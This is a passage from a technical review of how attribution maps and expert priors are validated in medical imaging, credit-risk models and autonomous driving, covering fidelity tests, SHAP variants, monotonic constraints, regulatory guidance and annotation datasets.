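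Another weakness of the NIH boxes is that the radiologist saw the recorded finding before drawing the box (Qiu, 2026, *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*). Software had extracted that finding from a written report, and a review of about 700 films from the NIH and another collection found that such labels often did not match what was visible. A radiologist told to look for pneumonia may box something they would otherwise have ignored.

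All of these annotations record expert judgement, so comparing them with an attribution map measures the map's plausibility. They can also help to test whether a prior is true, and to choose what to erase when testing whether a network's behaviour follows that prior. Showing that the prior improves diagnosis requires labelled films from another hospital. For a network trained on NIH films, CheXpert (the Stanford collection behind CheXlocalize) and VinDr-CXR (from two hospitals in Hanoi) can provide them.

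None of them can test fidelity on its own, so researchers test it by drawing artificial lesions into healthy brain scans. Software places each lesion, so its location is certain and no annotator is needed. This test has the same requirements and limits as the planted features described earlier.

Eye tracking is the least direct record of evidence, because a radiologist also looks at healthy areas to rule out disease. *CheXthought* (2026) tested whether training on radiologists' visual attention, supplied as coordinates, would change which parts of an image a model uses. On 300 new films, the average correlation between the model's Grad-CAM maps and the radiologists' attention fell from 0.083 to −0.004. The result shows that a model can learn from such coordinates without its maps moving towards them. It doesn't rule out an attribution prior based on gaze, because this training didn't penalise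 the maps.

### Maps compared with radiologists

Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with their second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, a common convolutional network, generally did best. Its average IoU was 26.6% below the radiologists', and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4% below theirs. The comparison used only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so missed diagnoses do not explain the gap.

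The results varied greatly by finding. The maps fell furthest below the radiologists on lung lesions, which are often small, with an IoU 76.2% lower and a hit rate 65.9% lower. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very accurately, with an AUC of 0.969, but the peak of its map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

Grad-CAM's IoU was 56.1% higher than the radiologists' for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and it was also higher for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher for either condition, so its higher IoU is probably due to radiologists outlining hazy areas differently from one another, rather than to Grad-CAM locating disease better than they do.

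In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) repeated the comparison with a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer they trained on NIH films. On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with a hit rate of 88.8% for the radiologists. The DenseNet's hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts in films from the NIH but 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in films from Hanoi.

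The high score for hearts is weaker evidence of accurate localisation because the heart is near the middle of almost every film. Qiu measured how much of a localisation score comes from position alone. His controls keep the box that a map produces at the same size but shift it, place it at random or centre it on the film. For enlarged hearts, the best control was right every time. Leaving hearts out lowered the average score of class activation mapping, a close relative of Grad-CAM, from 0.490 to 0.417.

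Both kinds of map beat the best control on only two to four of seven findings in the NIH data, and on two of eight in CheXlocalize. Three radiologists beat their controls on four to seven findings, so the test is not impossibly hard. The median box from class activation mapping was also 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's, and a box that large cannot have an IoU above 0.17 even if it contains the whole finding.

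Qiu also combined the classifier's map with a second map, which marks areas that look unusual compared with 1,000 other films and comes from a network trained without disease labels. The combined map overlapped better with the boxes in an exploratory analysis, but it was the least faithful of the three methods when he hid parts of the film and measured the classifier's response. This is unsurprising, because the second map describes the film and not the classifier. The gain in overlap is less certain than the loss of fidelity, because he designed the method using the same boxes on which he scored it.

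### Foundation models

Users can ask a general-purpose model that accepts images and text to locate a finding, without using an attribution method. Gosai and colleagues put an 8-by-8 grid over each CheXlocalize X-ray, told the model which finding was present and asked for the cell that best showed it. A cell counted as a hit if at least half of it lay inside the finding's outline.

| Source of the location | Average hit rate over nine findings |
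|---|---|
| Radiologists | 80.1% |
| Convolutional network with Grad-CAM | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 | 49.7% |
| GPT-4 | 39.1% |
| MedGemma, a medical model | 17.7% |
| Random cell | 11.9% |

These scores are from 2025, and newer models may do better. GPT-4 again shows the effect of position. It consistently chose central cells for enlarged hearts and scored 89.1%, while GPT-5 varied its answers more and scored 72.0%. MedGemma chose one of the same two cells in 96.7% of its answers with random variation turned off. GPT-5's mistakes were mostly near misses or in plausible places for the disease, and only 6.3% of its answers on frontal films were anatomically implausible.

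When a model locates a disease in answer to a question, it shows that it can find the disease when told what to look for. It might use other evidence when making a diagnosis, so the location is not an attribution. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested which evidence models use more directly by hiding small patches of each film and recording which patches changed the models' answers. They compared the results with the models' attention, which many people read as an explanation.

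For three versions of MedGemma and one general model, the correlation between attention and the effect of hiding a patch was slightly negative, from −0.05 to −0.17, so attention was nearly useless as a guide to what the models used. Attention also overlapped with radiologists' boxes no better than with shifted or random boxes. Hiding patches is an imperfect test because the model may use a substitute elsewhere in the film, but a faithful map should still have shown some positive correlation on average.

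### Can a map warn of a wrong diagnosis?

A hospital that uses a classifier usually has no outline to compare with its map. The map would still be useful if it looked different when the diagnosis was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with a measure that needs only the position of the chest:

E = (share of attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

If the chest covers 60% of the film and receives 96% of the attribution, E is 1.6. A uniform map has an E of 1. They calculated E for each finding that a network reported and checked whether it was higher for correct reports than for false alarms. The table gives the AUC for the DenseNet, where 0.5 means that E separates correct reports from false alarms no better than chance. The last column replaces E with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the decision threshold.

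| Hospital | Attribution inside the chest (E) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, where the network was trained | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

False alarms made up 47% to 66% of reports across the hospitals and networks, but their maps usually looked as reasonable as those of correct reports. Chapagai and colleagues also built a warning system that combined confidence with a check of whether the score changed when the film was mirrored. Adding E to this system raised the AUC by at most 0.005. In Hanoi, it lowered the AUC by 0.023 for the DenseNet, because the system had learned from NIH films that a higher E was a slightly bad sign, whereas in Hanoi it was a good one.

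The mix of diseases probably explains much of this reversal. Suppose maps for enlarged hearts always have a high E and maps for pneumonia a low one. If most false alarms at one hospital concern hearts and most at another concern pneumonia, a high E is a bad sign at the first and a good sign at the second, even if E doesn't help identify false alarms within either disease. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at each finding separately, E was close to useless at both the NIH and Hanoi.

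A map is also not an independent check on the prediction, because the two are mathematically linked. A DenseNet averages its last feature maps over all positions before calculating a score, so the average of the full class activation map equals the score minus a constant. A confident false positive must therefore have high values somewhere on its map, usually in the chest.

E is a crude measure because it counts attribution on a healthy lung as much as attribution on the diseased one. A more precise prior might work better, but it would require knowing where the disease is. We can therefore conclude little from these results about whether a lesion mask would help during training. However, they are strong evidence against reassuring a doctor that a diagnosis is right because the map covers the chest.

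In the same experiment, with thresholds chosen at the NIH, the DenseNet detected only 1 of 121 Stanford films with oedema (fluid in the lungs), although it still ranked films with oedema above others fairly well (AUC 0.83). No attribution map would fix this, and adjusting the threshold on a few local films would be a better first step than examining maps.

### Two shortcuts and the tests that followed

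Attributions have helped expose a shortcut in at least one well-known medical case. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied the COVID-19 classifiers described at the start, which had learned from X-rays of infected patients from one set of sources and uninfected patients from another. Attribution maps highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark left and right and the edges of the X-rays. When they swapped the markers between X-rays, the classifiers' scores changed.

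The classifiers performed worse when tested at new hospitals. This external test showed that they were unreliable, and would have done so without the maps, but it didn't show why. The maps highlighted markers as a possible cause, which the researchers could check by editing the films. Without that check, the markers would have been only a suspected cause.

The usual example of correcting a known artefact is the skin pictures described earlier, in which coloured patches appear only beside harmless lesions. In *Interpretations are useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) penalised the network during training for giving importance to the patches. That network did better on pictures without patches than one trained without the penalty.

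This test removed the shortcut, but it wasn't external, because the pictures came from the same collection. It also left out the most dangerous case, a cancer with a patch beside it, which a network that relies on patches would tend to call harmless. The collection contains no such pictures, so a tester would have to paste patches onto pictures of cancers and check that the score stays the same. In later experiments by Heo and colleagues, most of the gain in the worst group came from calling fewer lesions cancer, which is another reason for caution. The evidence supports using a prior against a visible, well-marked artefact, but it doesn't yet show that doctors at another clinic would miss fewer cancers.

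### What a mask cannot express

A mask works best for a disease with a clear edge. Oedema can spread through both lungs, so its mask may exclude very little of the chest. Pneumonia is even harder to mask. Saporta and colleagues left it out of CheXlocalize because it is a clinical diagnosis rather than something visible on a film. Radiologists can box a cloudy area that might be pneumonia, but the diagnosis may depend on the patient's fever or blood tests.

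Narrowing a network's focus can also suit some lesions better than others. *ACAT* (Fontanella, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) used attribution maps instead of expert masks to direct a network towards parts of brain scans. Accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points overall and from 23.7% to 30.2% for the smallest strokes, but it fell from 87.7% to 84.9% for the largest. The drop may be due to flaws in the maps, which came from another network, but a mask that covers only part of a large lesion could do similar harm.

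Masks also don't capture texture. Scarring of the lungs, for example, has a characteristic net-like pattern, and a mask records only where that pattern is. A network's attributions could therefore match the mask even if the network is responding to the average brightness of those pixels. To test for texture, a developer could blur the region slightly, which removes the fine pattern but keeps the brightness, and see whether the score falls.

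Some signs of disease are the absence of a normal feature. To recognise a collapsed lung, for example, radiologists look for missing lung markings near the chest wall. They can outline the empty area, but the network may need to compare it with the healthy lung on the other side, which a mask of that area excludes. Radiologists also can't outline a small region as evidence that a film is normal, because the evidence is the absence of disease everywhere in the film.

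Valid evidence can also lie far from the disease. In a severe lung collapse, trapped air pushes the heart towards the other side of the chest. An enlarged heart makes it more likely that haze in the lungs is fluid from heart failure rather than an infection. Penalizing attribution to everything outside the lungs would discourage a network from using either clue. Before training, the developer should therefore ask radiologists where the disease is and which other parts of the film could change their diagnosis.

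### Do explanations help clinicians?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is especially relevant because it included models that used shortcuts. In this randomised study, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from short case descriptions that included a chest X-ray. Without help, they were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with explanations raised it by 4.4.

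In other cases, clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, which relied on irrelevant features such as the patient's age. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, so the explanations may have helped a little, but they clearly did not protect clinicians from the biased model. This is a serious problem for the common argument that doctors will notice when a model relies on the wrong features.

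*Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* cites a tuberculosis study in which ten of 13 physicians (77%) diagnosed X-rays more accurately with visual explanations. If each physician had been equally likely to improve or get worse, at least ten would have improved about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because the study included so few physicians.

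Neither study tested whether explanations that better match a radiologist's expectations lead to better decisions. Researchers could test this by showing two groups of clinicians the same predictions. One group would see maps from an unguided network, and the other would see maps from a network trained with masks. The researchers would need to count how often clinicians accept both correct and wrong predictions. More plausible maps could easily lead to worse decisions, since a false alarm with a convincing map may be harder to reject.

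### What regulators and guidelines ask

According to Gosai and colleagues, US regulation treats software that classifies a disease as computer-aided diagnosis and software that marks the location of a finding as computer-aided detection. A heat map can blur this distinction because a developer may intend it to show what the network used, while a radiologist may read it as the location of the disease. Accuracy in diagnosis would not justify the radiologist's reading, as the results for support devices in CheXlocalize show.

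In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators published non-binding guiding principles on the transparency of medical devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as clearly communicating information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, *when available*, its logic. An attribution map is one way to communicate a model's logic, but an unfaithful map would misrepresent it.

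Research guidelines are more specific about evidence. Under the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging, which Chapagai and colleagues followed, researchers should describe any explanation method, such as a saliency map, and how they validated it. The checklist does not specify what counts as validation, so a study could report overlap with a radiologist's mask and never test fidelity. International consensus guidance on trustworthy AI in health care lists explainability among its six principles. To meet the purpose of these documents, developers should state whether a map is meant to show the location of disease or the evidence the network used, because validating location requires a comparison with radiologists, while validating the evidence used requires tests on the network itself.

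## What can be validated in financial models?

A loan application is a row of numbers and categories, such as income, debts and missed payments, and most fraud and bank risk models use similar records. Experts can't draw masks on these records as they can on medical images, so a credit officer's knowledge takes the form of statements about how each entry should affect the estimated risk. Some of these priors are easier to validate than any in medical imaging, because a tester can check them against the model's whole function without using attributions.

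Four kinds of prior are common. A developer can impose each of them on the function or on its attributions.

| Prior | Imposed on the function | Imposed on the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Sign: more missed payments should not lower the estimated risk | Forbid any step in the wrong direction | Penalise attributions or gradients with the wrong sign |
| Exclusion: nationality should not count | Remove the input | Push its attribution towards zero |
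| Magnitude: one more missed payment should add at most 10 percentage points | Cap the size of each step | Penalise attributions above the cap |
| Stable reasons: similar applicants should get similar reasons for a refusal | Use an additive model, which shows each feature's contribution exactly | Penalise differences in attributions between similar applicants |

The prior still has to be true, even if it seems obvious. Thieves often test a stolen card with a tiny purchase. If a fraud model is constrained never to rate a larger payment as less suspicious than a smaller one, it cannot rate that purchase as riskier than an otherwise identical larger one.

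### Proving that a model is monotonic

A model f is monotonic in feature i if raising that feature, with all the others held fixed, never lowers the output:

f(x₁, …, xᵢ + δ, …, x_d) ≥ f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, x_d) for every x and every δ ≥ 0

In a logistic regression, predicted risk never falls as a feature increases if that feature's coefficient is zero or positive. XGBoost adds up decision trees, which split applicants by tests such as whether they have missed more than two payments. While growing a tree, the software can reject any split that gives a lower value to the branch with more missed payments, and stop later splits from reversing that order. Each tree's output then never falls as missed payments increase, so neither does their sum.

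An auditor can confirm that a decision tree is monotonic in the number of missed payments without trusting the training software. A tree has a finite number of leaves, so the auditor can compare every pair of leaves that an applicant could move between by changing only the number of missed payments. This proves the property for every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the data. Proofs are harder for large neural networks, unless the developer restricts the weights so that the network must be monotonic.

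An attribution penalty cannot give the same assurance, because a positive attribution does not mean that the output rises with the feature. Suppose a model estimates the risk of default at 5% for applicants with no missed payments, 20% for one, 15% for two and 30% for three. With zero missed payments as the baseline, a penalty on negative attributions would be zero, even though a second missed payment lowers the estimated risk. A penalty on negative gradients applies only at the training points, as it did with shortcuts, so the output can still fall between them. It also has no effect on a decision tree, whose output is flat almost everywhere and so has no negative gradients to penalize.

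Even a proof that a model satisfies a constraint doesn't show that the constraint expresses what the credit officer meant. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study by the US non-profit FinRegLab with researchers at Stanford, describes models that treat mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late as separate features. Suppose each payment counts only in its latest category, and a model adds 3 points of risk for every payment 30 days late and 1 point for every payment 60 days late. The model is monotonic in both features, but when a payment slips from 30 to 60 days late, the estimated risk falls by 2 points. To prevent this, the developer also has to require that a 60-day delay adds at least as much risk as a 30-day one.

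### Interventional and conditional SHAP

When SHAP calculates the effect of a feature, it has to fill in the features it treats as missing. Interventional SHAP takes their values from other applicants, whatever the known features are. Conditional SHAP uses the values they tend to have given the known features. For a set S of known features, the two versions average different outputs:

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, Z) ], with the missing features Z taken from other applicants

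conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The choice can decide whether a model passes a test. For example, a model might be f = x₁, where x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Both features have a mean of 0 and equal 1 for the applicant in question. The prior is that x₂ should receive no attribution.

| Known features | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
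| x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the interventional version, adding x₁ always raises the output by 1 and adding x₂ never changes it, so the attributions are (1, 0) and the model passes. Under the conditional version, whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5), so the model fails.

Each answer is correct for a different question. The interventional answer is relevant if the prior means that the software must not read x₂. If the prior means that decisions must not use the information in x₂, the interventional zero is falsely reassuring, because x₁ contains all of that information.

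The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 also give every real applicant the same score. Interventional SHAP gives them attributions of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), while conditional SHAP gives all three (0.5, 0.5). A penalty on interventional attributions could therefore move a model from x₂ to x₁ and satisfy the prior without changing any lending decisions.

A sign test based on conditional SHAP can fail a model that obeys the prior. Suppose a risk score is 0.2m − h, where m is missed payments and h is the length of the credit history. The score obeys the prior that more missed payments raise risk. Both features are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8 because people with long histories have had more time to miss a payment. For an applicant with m = 1 and h = 0, if only m is known, the expected value of h is 0.8 and the expected score is −0.6. Adding m first therefore changes the score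 by −0.6, while adding it after h changes it by +0.2. The conditional attribution is the average, −0.2, which has the wrong sign. Interventional SHAP gives +0.2. If a function never decreases as a feature rises, that feature's interventional attribution never decreases when only that feature rises.

### Testing explanations on real credit data

Blattner and Spiess tested whether explanation tools identify the features that lead a model to refuse credit. Seven companies applied their tools to the same credit models, and the researchers also tested several open-source tools. The models were trained on a representative sample of US credit records from 2009 to 2017 and ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features.

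Real credit data have no known correct attribution, so the researchers compared the tools with simple benchmarks. In one test, they took the features a tool had highlighted for a refused applicant and checked whether other applicants with similar credit characteristics were also likely to be refused. In another, they changed the highlighted features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. They then repeated this with randomly chosen features and with features closely correlated with the highlighted ones.

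Some tools beat both benchmarks, while others did no better than random features. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models. The best tools largely agreed with each other, particularly when the researchers grouped related features, such as those about late mortgage payments.

The test is demanding because it includes a comparison with correlated features, so a tool cannot pass just by picking a feature from the right area of the credit report. But the test can only rank tools, not show that the best one found the true main reasons. The data provider also required the researchers to hide the descriptions of some features, which limited their use of domain knowledge and prevented them from translating the results into the reasons that lenders give applicants. The study therefore supports the fidelity of some tools but offers little evidence about domain priors.

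### Reasons that change from run to run

An applicant who asks twice why a bank refused a loan should get the same answer. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the applicant fixed and calculated SHAP values five times, filling in missing features from a different sample of 100 people each time. They used several data sets, including German Credit (988 applicants, 16 features) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000 people, 10 features).

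For a neural network on German Credit, the feature that was most important on average ranked first in about 96% to 97% of the runs. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranked first in 70.2%, and two runs disagreed about the most important feature 42.9% of the time. Choosing the 100 people more carefully reduced this disagreement to 32.0%. The calculation covered every combination of known and missing features among the ten, so the choice of people probably caused the disagreement.

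The usual measure of stability, the distance between lists of attributions, would not have revealed the problem. Hwang and colleagues also calculated these distances, and practically none exceeded their threshold for notable disagreement. Several features probably had attributions of similar size, so small changes were enough to reorder them. The order matters for refusals because an applicant sees a ranked list of reasons, not the numbers behind it.

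Making an explanation repeatable does not ensure that it is correct. Summarising the training data as a few clusters, a common shortcut, greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the top-three feature lists produced this way differed notably from the list based on the full training data, compared with 6% when random samples were used instead. On German Credit, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found LIME more stable than SHAP, but only six of LIME's top ten features matched SHAP's.

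A larger sample should help, and explaining a single refusal would still take only a modest amount of computing time. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions, or roughly ten seconds each. With ten times as many people in the sample, each explanation would take under two minutes.

Retraining a model can also change its feature attributions. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on 2005 records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The models performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked 79 features by total absolute SHAP value over all customers. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. In the middle of the ranking, one indicator of repayment status in August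 had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree, was 0.9775, but some of that agreement is trivial. The feature that always ranked last marks an eight-month payment delay in April, which applied to only two customers, so the models had almost no opportunity to use it. The rankings also cover all customers together, while a refused applicant needs reasons that apply to their own case.

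Imposing a sign is also risky because the data's codes for late payment may not mean what their labels suggest. Lin and Wang's tables list 28 customers as one month late in August and 3,927 as two months late, although only four were listed as one month late in July. If the labels are wrong, a constraint based on them could be wrong even if the prior about late payments is true.

Similar people can also get different reasons from the same model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example where close neighbours of almost the same age have SHAP values with opposite signs. SHAP values are only as stable as the model they describe, so a lender that wants consistent reasons may need to constrain the model as well as the explanation.

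### Missing outcomes for refused applicants

A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. This can make a true prior look false.

Suppose 1,000 applicants have recently missed payments, and 400 of them would default if they received a loan. The lender's staff approve only 100 of them, using documents that are not in the model's data, and 5 of those 100 default. The lender approves everyone without missed payments, and 10% of them default. In the loan records, missed payments therefore seem to lower the risk of default from 10% to 5%.

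An unconstrained model would learn this false relationship, and a monotonic constraint would prevent it. But the constraint would probably lower accuracy on held-out loans, because the same staff selected those borrowers. Ordinary validation would then make the prior look wrong, even though the prior is right about applicants in general.

Without further assumptions, the records show only that the default rate among people with missed payments is between 0.5% and 90.5%. The rate is 0.5% if none of the 900 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 90.5% if all of them would have.

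The lender could estimate the default rate among people it would normally refuse by approving a small random sample of them. In this example, about 22 of 50 such loans would default, and the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is enough to show that the risk is well above 10%, but the lender has to pay for the defaults, and some borrowers end up with debts they can't repay. A cheaper option is to check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This leaves out anyone whom every lender refused, and someone who repaid a smaller loan might not have repaid this one.

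Synthetic applicants are useful because the designer decides who would repay. A tester can hide the outcomes of the refused applicants, train models with and without the prior, and score both on all applicants. This shows whether the prior would help under the assumed pattern of refusals, but not whether a real lender follows that pattern. As with the flight-delay benchmark, the tester also has to check that any reference attributions describe the trained model.

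### Changing conditions, proxies and confidential data

A recession can change an explanation even when the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose each missed payment adds 4 points of risk, and an applicant has missed one. If the comparison group averages 0.5 missed payments, the attribution is +2 points. If the lender updates the group during a recession and its average rises to 1.5, the attribution becomes −2 points, and missed payments no longer count against the applicant. The model still adds risk for each missed payment, so it would still pass a monotonicity test. A prior on the sign or size of an attribution therefore needs to specify a date as well as a comparison group.

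Drift can also make a prior less useful. If a government lets borrowers postpone payments during a crisis, a clean payment record becomes weaker evidence that a borrower is not in difficulty. The sign of the prior may still be right, but a model with fixed magnitudes would give the record too much weight. Blattner and Spiess found that some tools could account for much of the change in a model's predictions and performance on data from another period. Such tools can help a lender identify which features have changed, but the lender still needs new repayment data to check whether the prior remains true.

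Removing a feature such as nationality from the inputs guarantees that the model cannot use it directly, but other features may reveal it, as the copy did in the SHAP example. To measure this, a tester can train a second model to predict the excluded feature from the remaining ones. If it predicts well, the information is available to the credit model, but the credit model may not use it. The tester should therefore also compare the credit model's decisions and errors between groups.

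Deleting the features that contribute most to a disparity may not help much either, even when the attribution is useful for describing the disparity. When Blattner and Spiess followed companies' recommendations to drop a few such features, fairness did not improve significantly and predictions became significantly worse. Methods that searched for a fairer model during training found better compromises between fairness and predictive performance.

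Outsiders can check little of this on current lending because credit records are confidential. Public studies repeatedly use a few old datasets. The Taiwan data are from 2005, German Credit became public in 1994, and Give Me Some Credit comes from a 2011 competition. Results on these datasets can reveal a flaw in an explanation method, but they are weak evidence that a prior suits today's borrowers.

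### US rules on reasons for refusal

The US rules on refusals are mainly about fidelity. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient, according to the regulation's text as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

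Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. This applies even if the factor's connection with creditworthiness is unclear; the commentary's example is the age of a car. A lender may therefore use a prior to build a more sensible model, but not to replace an odd reason with a more plausible one. Lin and Wang sensibly recommend extra scrutiny before a lender uses features with unstable ranks in explanations to customers, but the lender could not omit such a feature if it was a principal reason for the refusal.

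The commentary accepts two ways of choosing reasons, and they can give different results. A lender may choose the features on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for payment history and 20 for existing debt. If all applicants average 45 and 30, the shortfalls are 15 and 10, so payment history is the main reason. If those who barely passed average 35 and 29, the shortfalls are 5 and 9, so existing debt is the main reason.

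For an additive scorecard, these shortfalls equal the interventional SHAP values with the sign reversed when the chosen group is used as the comparison. The commentary also allows other methods that produce substantially similar results. It includes no guidance on how to judge similarity when the two accepted methods differ, or how to divide the effect of an interaction among the features involved.

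These duties remain, although the CFPB withdrew two circulars about them on 12 May 2025. Its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists a 2022 circular on refusals based on complex algorithms and a later one on the use of sample forms.

Rules on proxies have changed more. In April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the agency's interpretation. Disparate-impact claims also remain possible under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, and Mondaq (2026) advises lenders to keep testing for disparate impact and look for proxy discrimination. An interventional attribution of zero for an excluded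 feature would not rule out either.

### Model risk and supervisors

US guidance on bank models also changed in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) to replace guidance from 2011. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

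The guidance mentions interpretability measures and comparison with other models as ways to assess whether a model's design is sound, but it sets no standard for attributions. It also recommends comparing predictions with real outcomes, and says this helps to evaluate expert judgement when a model relies heavily on it. A domain prior is a form of expert judgement, so a bank should test it against outcomes, although the test is limited because outcomes are missing for refused applicants. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even if the vendor keeps the code and data secret. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, and KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models.

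The agencies also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Blattner and Spiess had cited that bulletin for the view that every relationship in a credit model should be intuitive and defensible. Banks can still require this of their own models, but one of the clearest official sources for sign priors is no longer in force.

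The Swiss regulator FINMA also made explainability a key point for banks in December 2024, according to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*. In September 2025, the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, published *Managing explanations*, which presents the views of Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) rather than official policy. According to Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative*, the limits the paper identifies in current methods include unfaithful explanations, instability and the absence of ground truth.

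Their abstract, reposted by nocash.ro, suggests that regulators may need to accept less explainable models that perform better, provided banks manage the risks. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, it raises the option of an output floor, which stops a model from lowering the requirement below a set level. A floor would limit the harm from a faulty model even if no attribution method revealed the fault.

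## What can be validated in autonomous driving?

A driving model receives camera images, often with the car's speed and a navigation instruction, and outputs either steering and acceleration or a planned path. Priors about which parts of the scene should influence that output are easier to test than priors in medicine or lending. A developer can simulate the same street with and without a pedestrian and compare what the car does, whereas nobody can take the same X-ray of a patient without the tumour.

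### Gaze, important objects, rules and paths

Some priors come from drivers' gaze, on the assumption that a model should rely on where drivers look. Others come from people who mark or rank important objects.

Traffic rules provide conditional statements, such as "if the light for the car's lane is red, the car should stop." These are easy to test, because a tester can switch the light to green and check whether the car sets off. They also have exceptions, such as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

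The planned path can also serve as a prior, since an object on the path should usually matter more than one behind a wall. *GGDriver* (2026) builds this prior into a planner that focuses on the image patches along each candidate path.

The best-known gaze collections are DR(eye)VE and BDD-A. BDD-OIA records which actions are possible in a scene and why. According to *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023), Rank2Tell ranks the road users that could influence the car. *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving* (Gupta, Biswas and colleagues, 2023) introduced HOIST, a set of simulated scenes in which licensed drivers drew boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for.

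| Data set | Size | Annotation | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR(eye)VE, gaze | 74 drives of five minutes | Eight drivers wore eye-tracking glasses in a real car | Unknown, with one driver per drive |
| BDD-A, gaze | 1,232 clips of braking in busy traffic | 45 people watched the clips in a laboratory | Measurable, with several viewers per clip |
| BDD-OIA, actions and reasons | 22,924 clips of five seconds | Annotators chose from 4 actions and 21 reasons | Unknown, with one set of labels per clip |
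| Rank2Tell, ranked road users | 116 clips at intersections | Five annotators located, ranked and described them | Measurable |
| HOIST, important objects | 409 clips of 13 seconds | At least five drivers per clip drew boxes | Measurable |

Gaze is weak ground truth for what matters in driving. A driver may stare at an irrelevant billboard, or notice a cyclist in their peripheral vision without looking directly at them. Gupta and colleagues add that inexperienced drivers may not look at important objects. BDD-A recorded the gaze of people who were not steering. Drivers also mostly look at the road ahead, so a fixed blob in the middle of the image can overlap well with gaze, much as a central box did with enlarged hearts. *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents* (2019) included a sensible control for this, a mask made from the average of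 all recorded gaze.

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems, but *On-Road Object Importance Estimation* (2024) warns that drivers disagree about importance and that such labels have usually had no procedure for checking them. The labels therefore depend heavily on the voting rule. HOIST treats an object as important if at least three people marked it and as unimportant if at most one did, and it ignores objects with two votes. *CausalAgents* (2022), which labels recorded traffic from Waymo, counts an object as relevant if any of its five labellers marked it, because its purpose is to find objects that a tester can safely remove. An object with one vote is therefore unimportant in HOIST but relevant in *CausalAgents*. HOIST's rule also excludes some of the hardest cases, which probably raises methods' scores.

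### Removing and moving objects

*Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) defined a risk object as one that influences the driver's behaviour, and identified it by removing objects from a driving model's input. *Potential Field as Scene Affordance for Behavior Change-Based Visual Risk Object Identification* (2024) describes the procedure. When the model predicts that the car should stop, the software removes one object from every frame, fills the gap with plausible background and runs the model again. The object whose removal changes the prediction most is the risk object.

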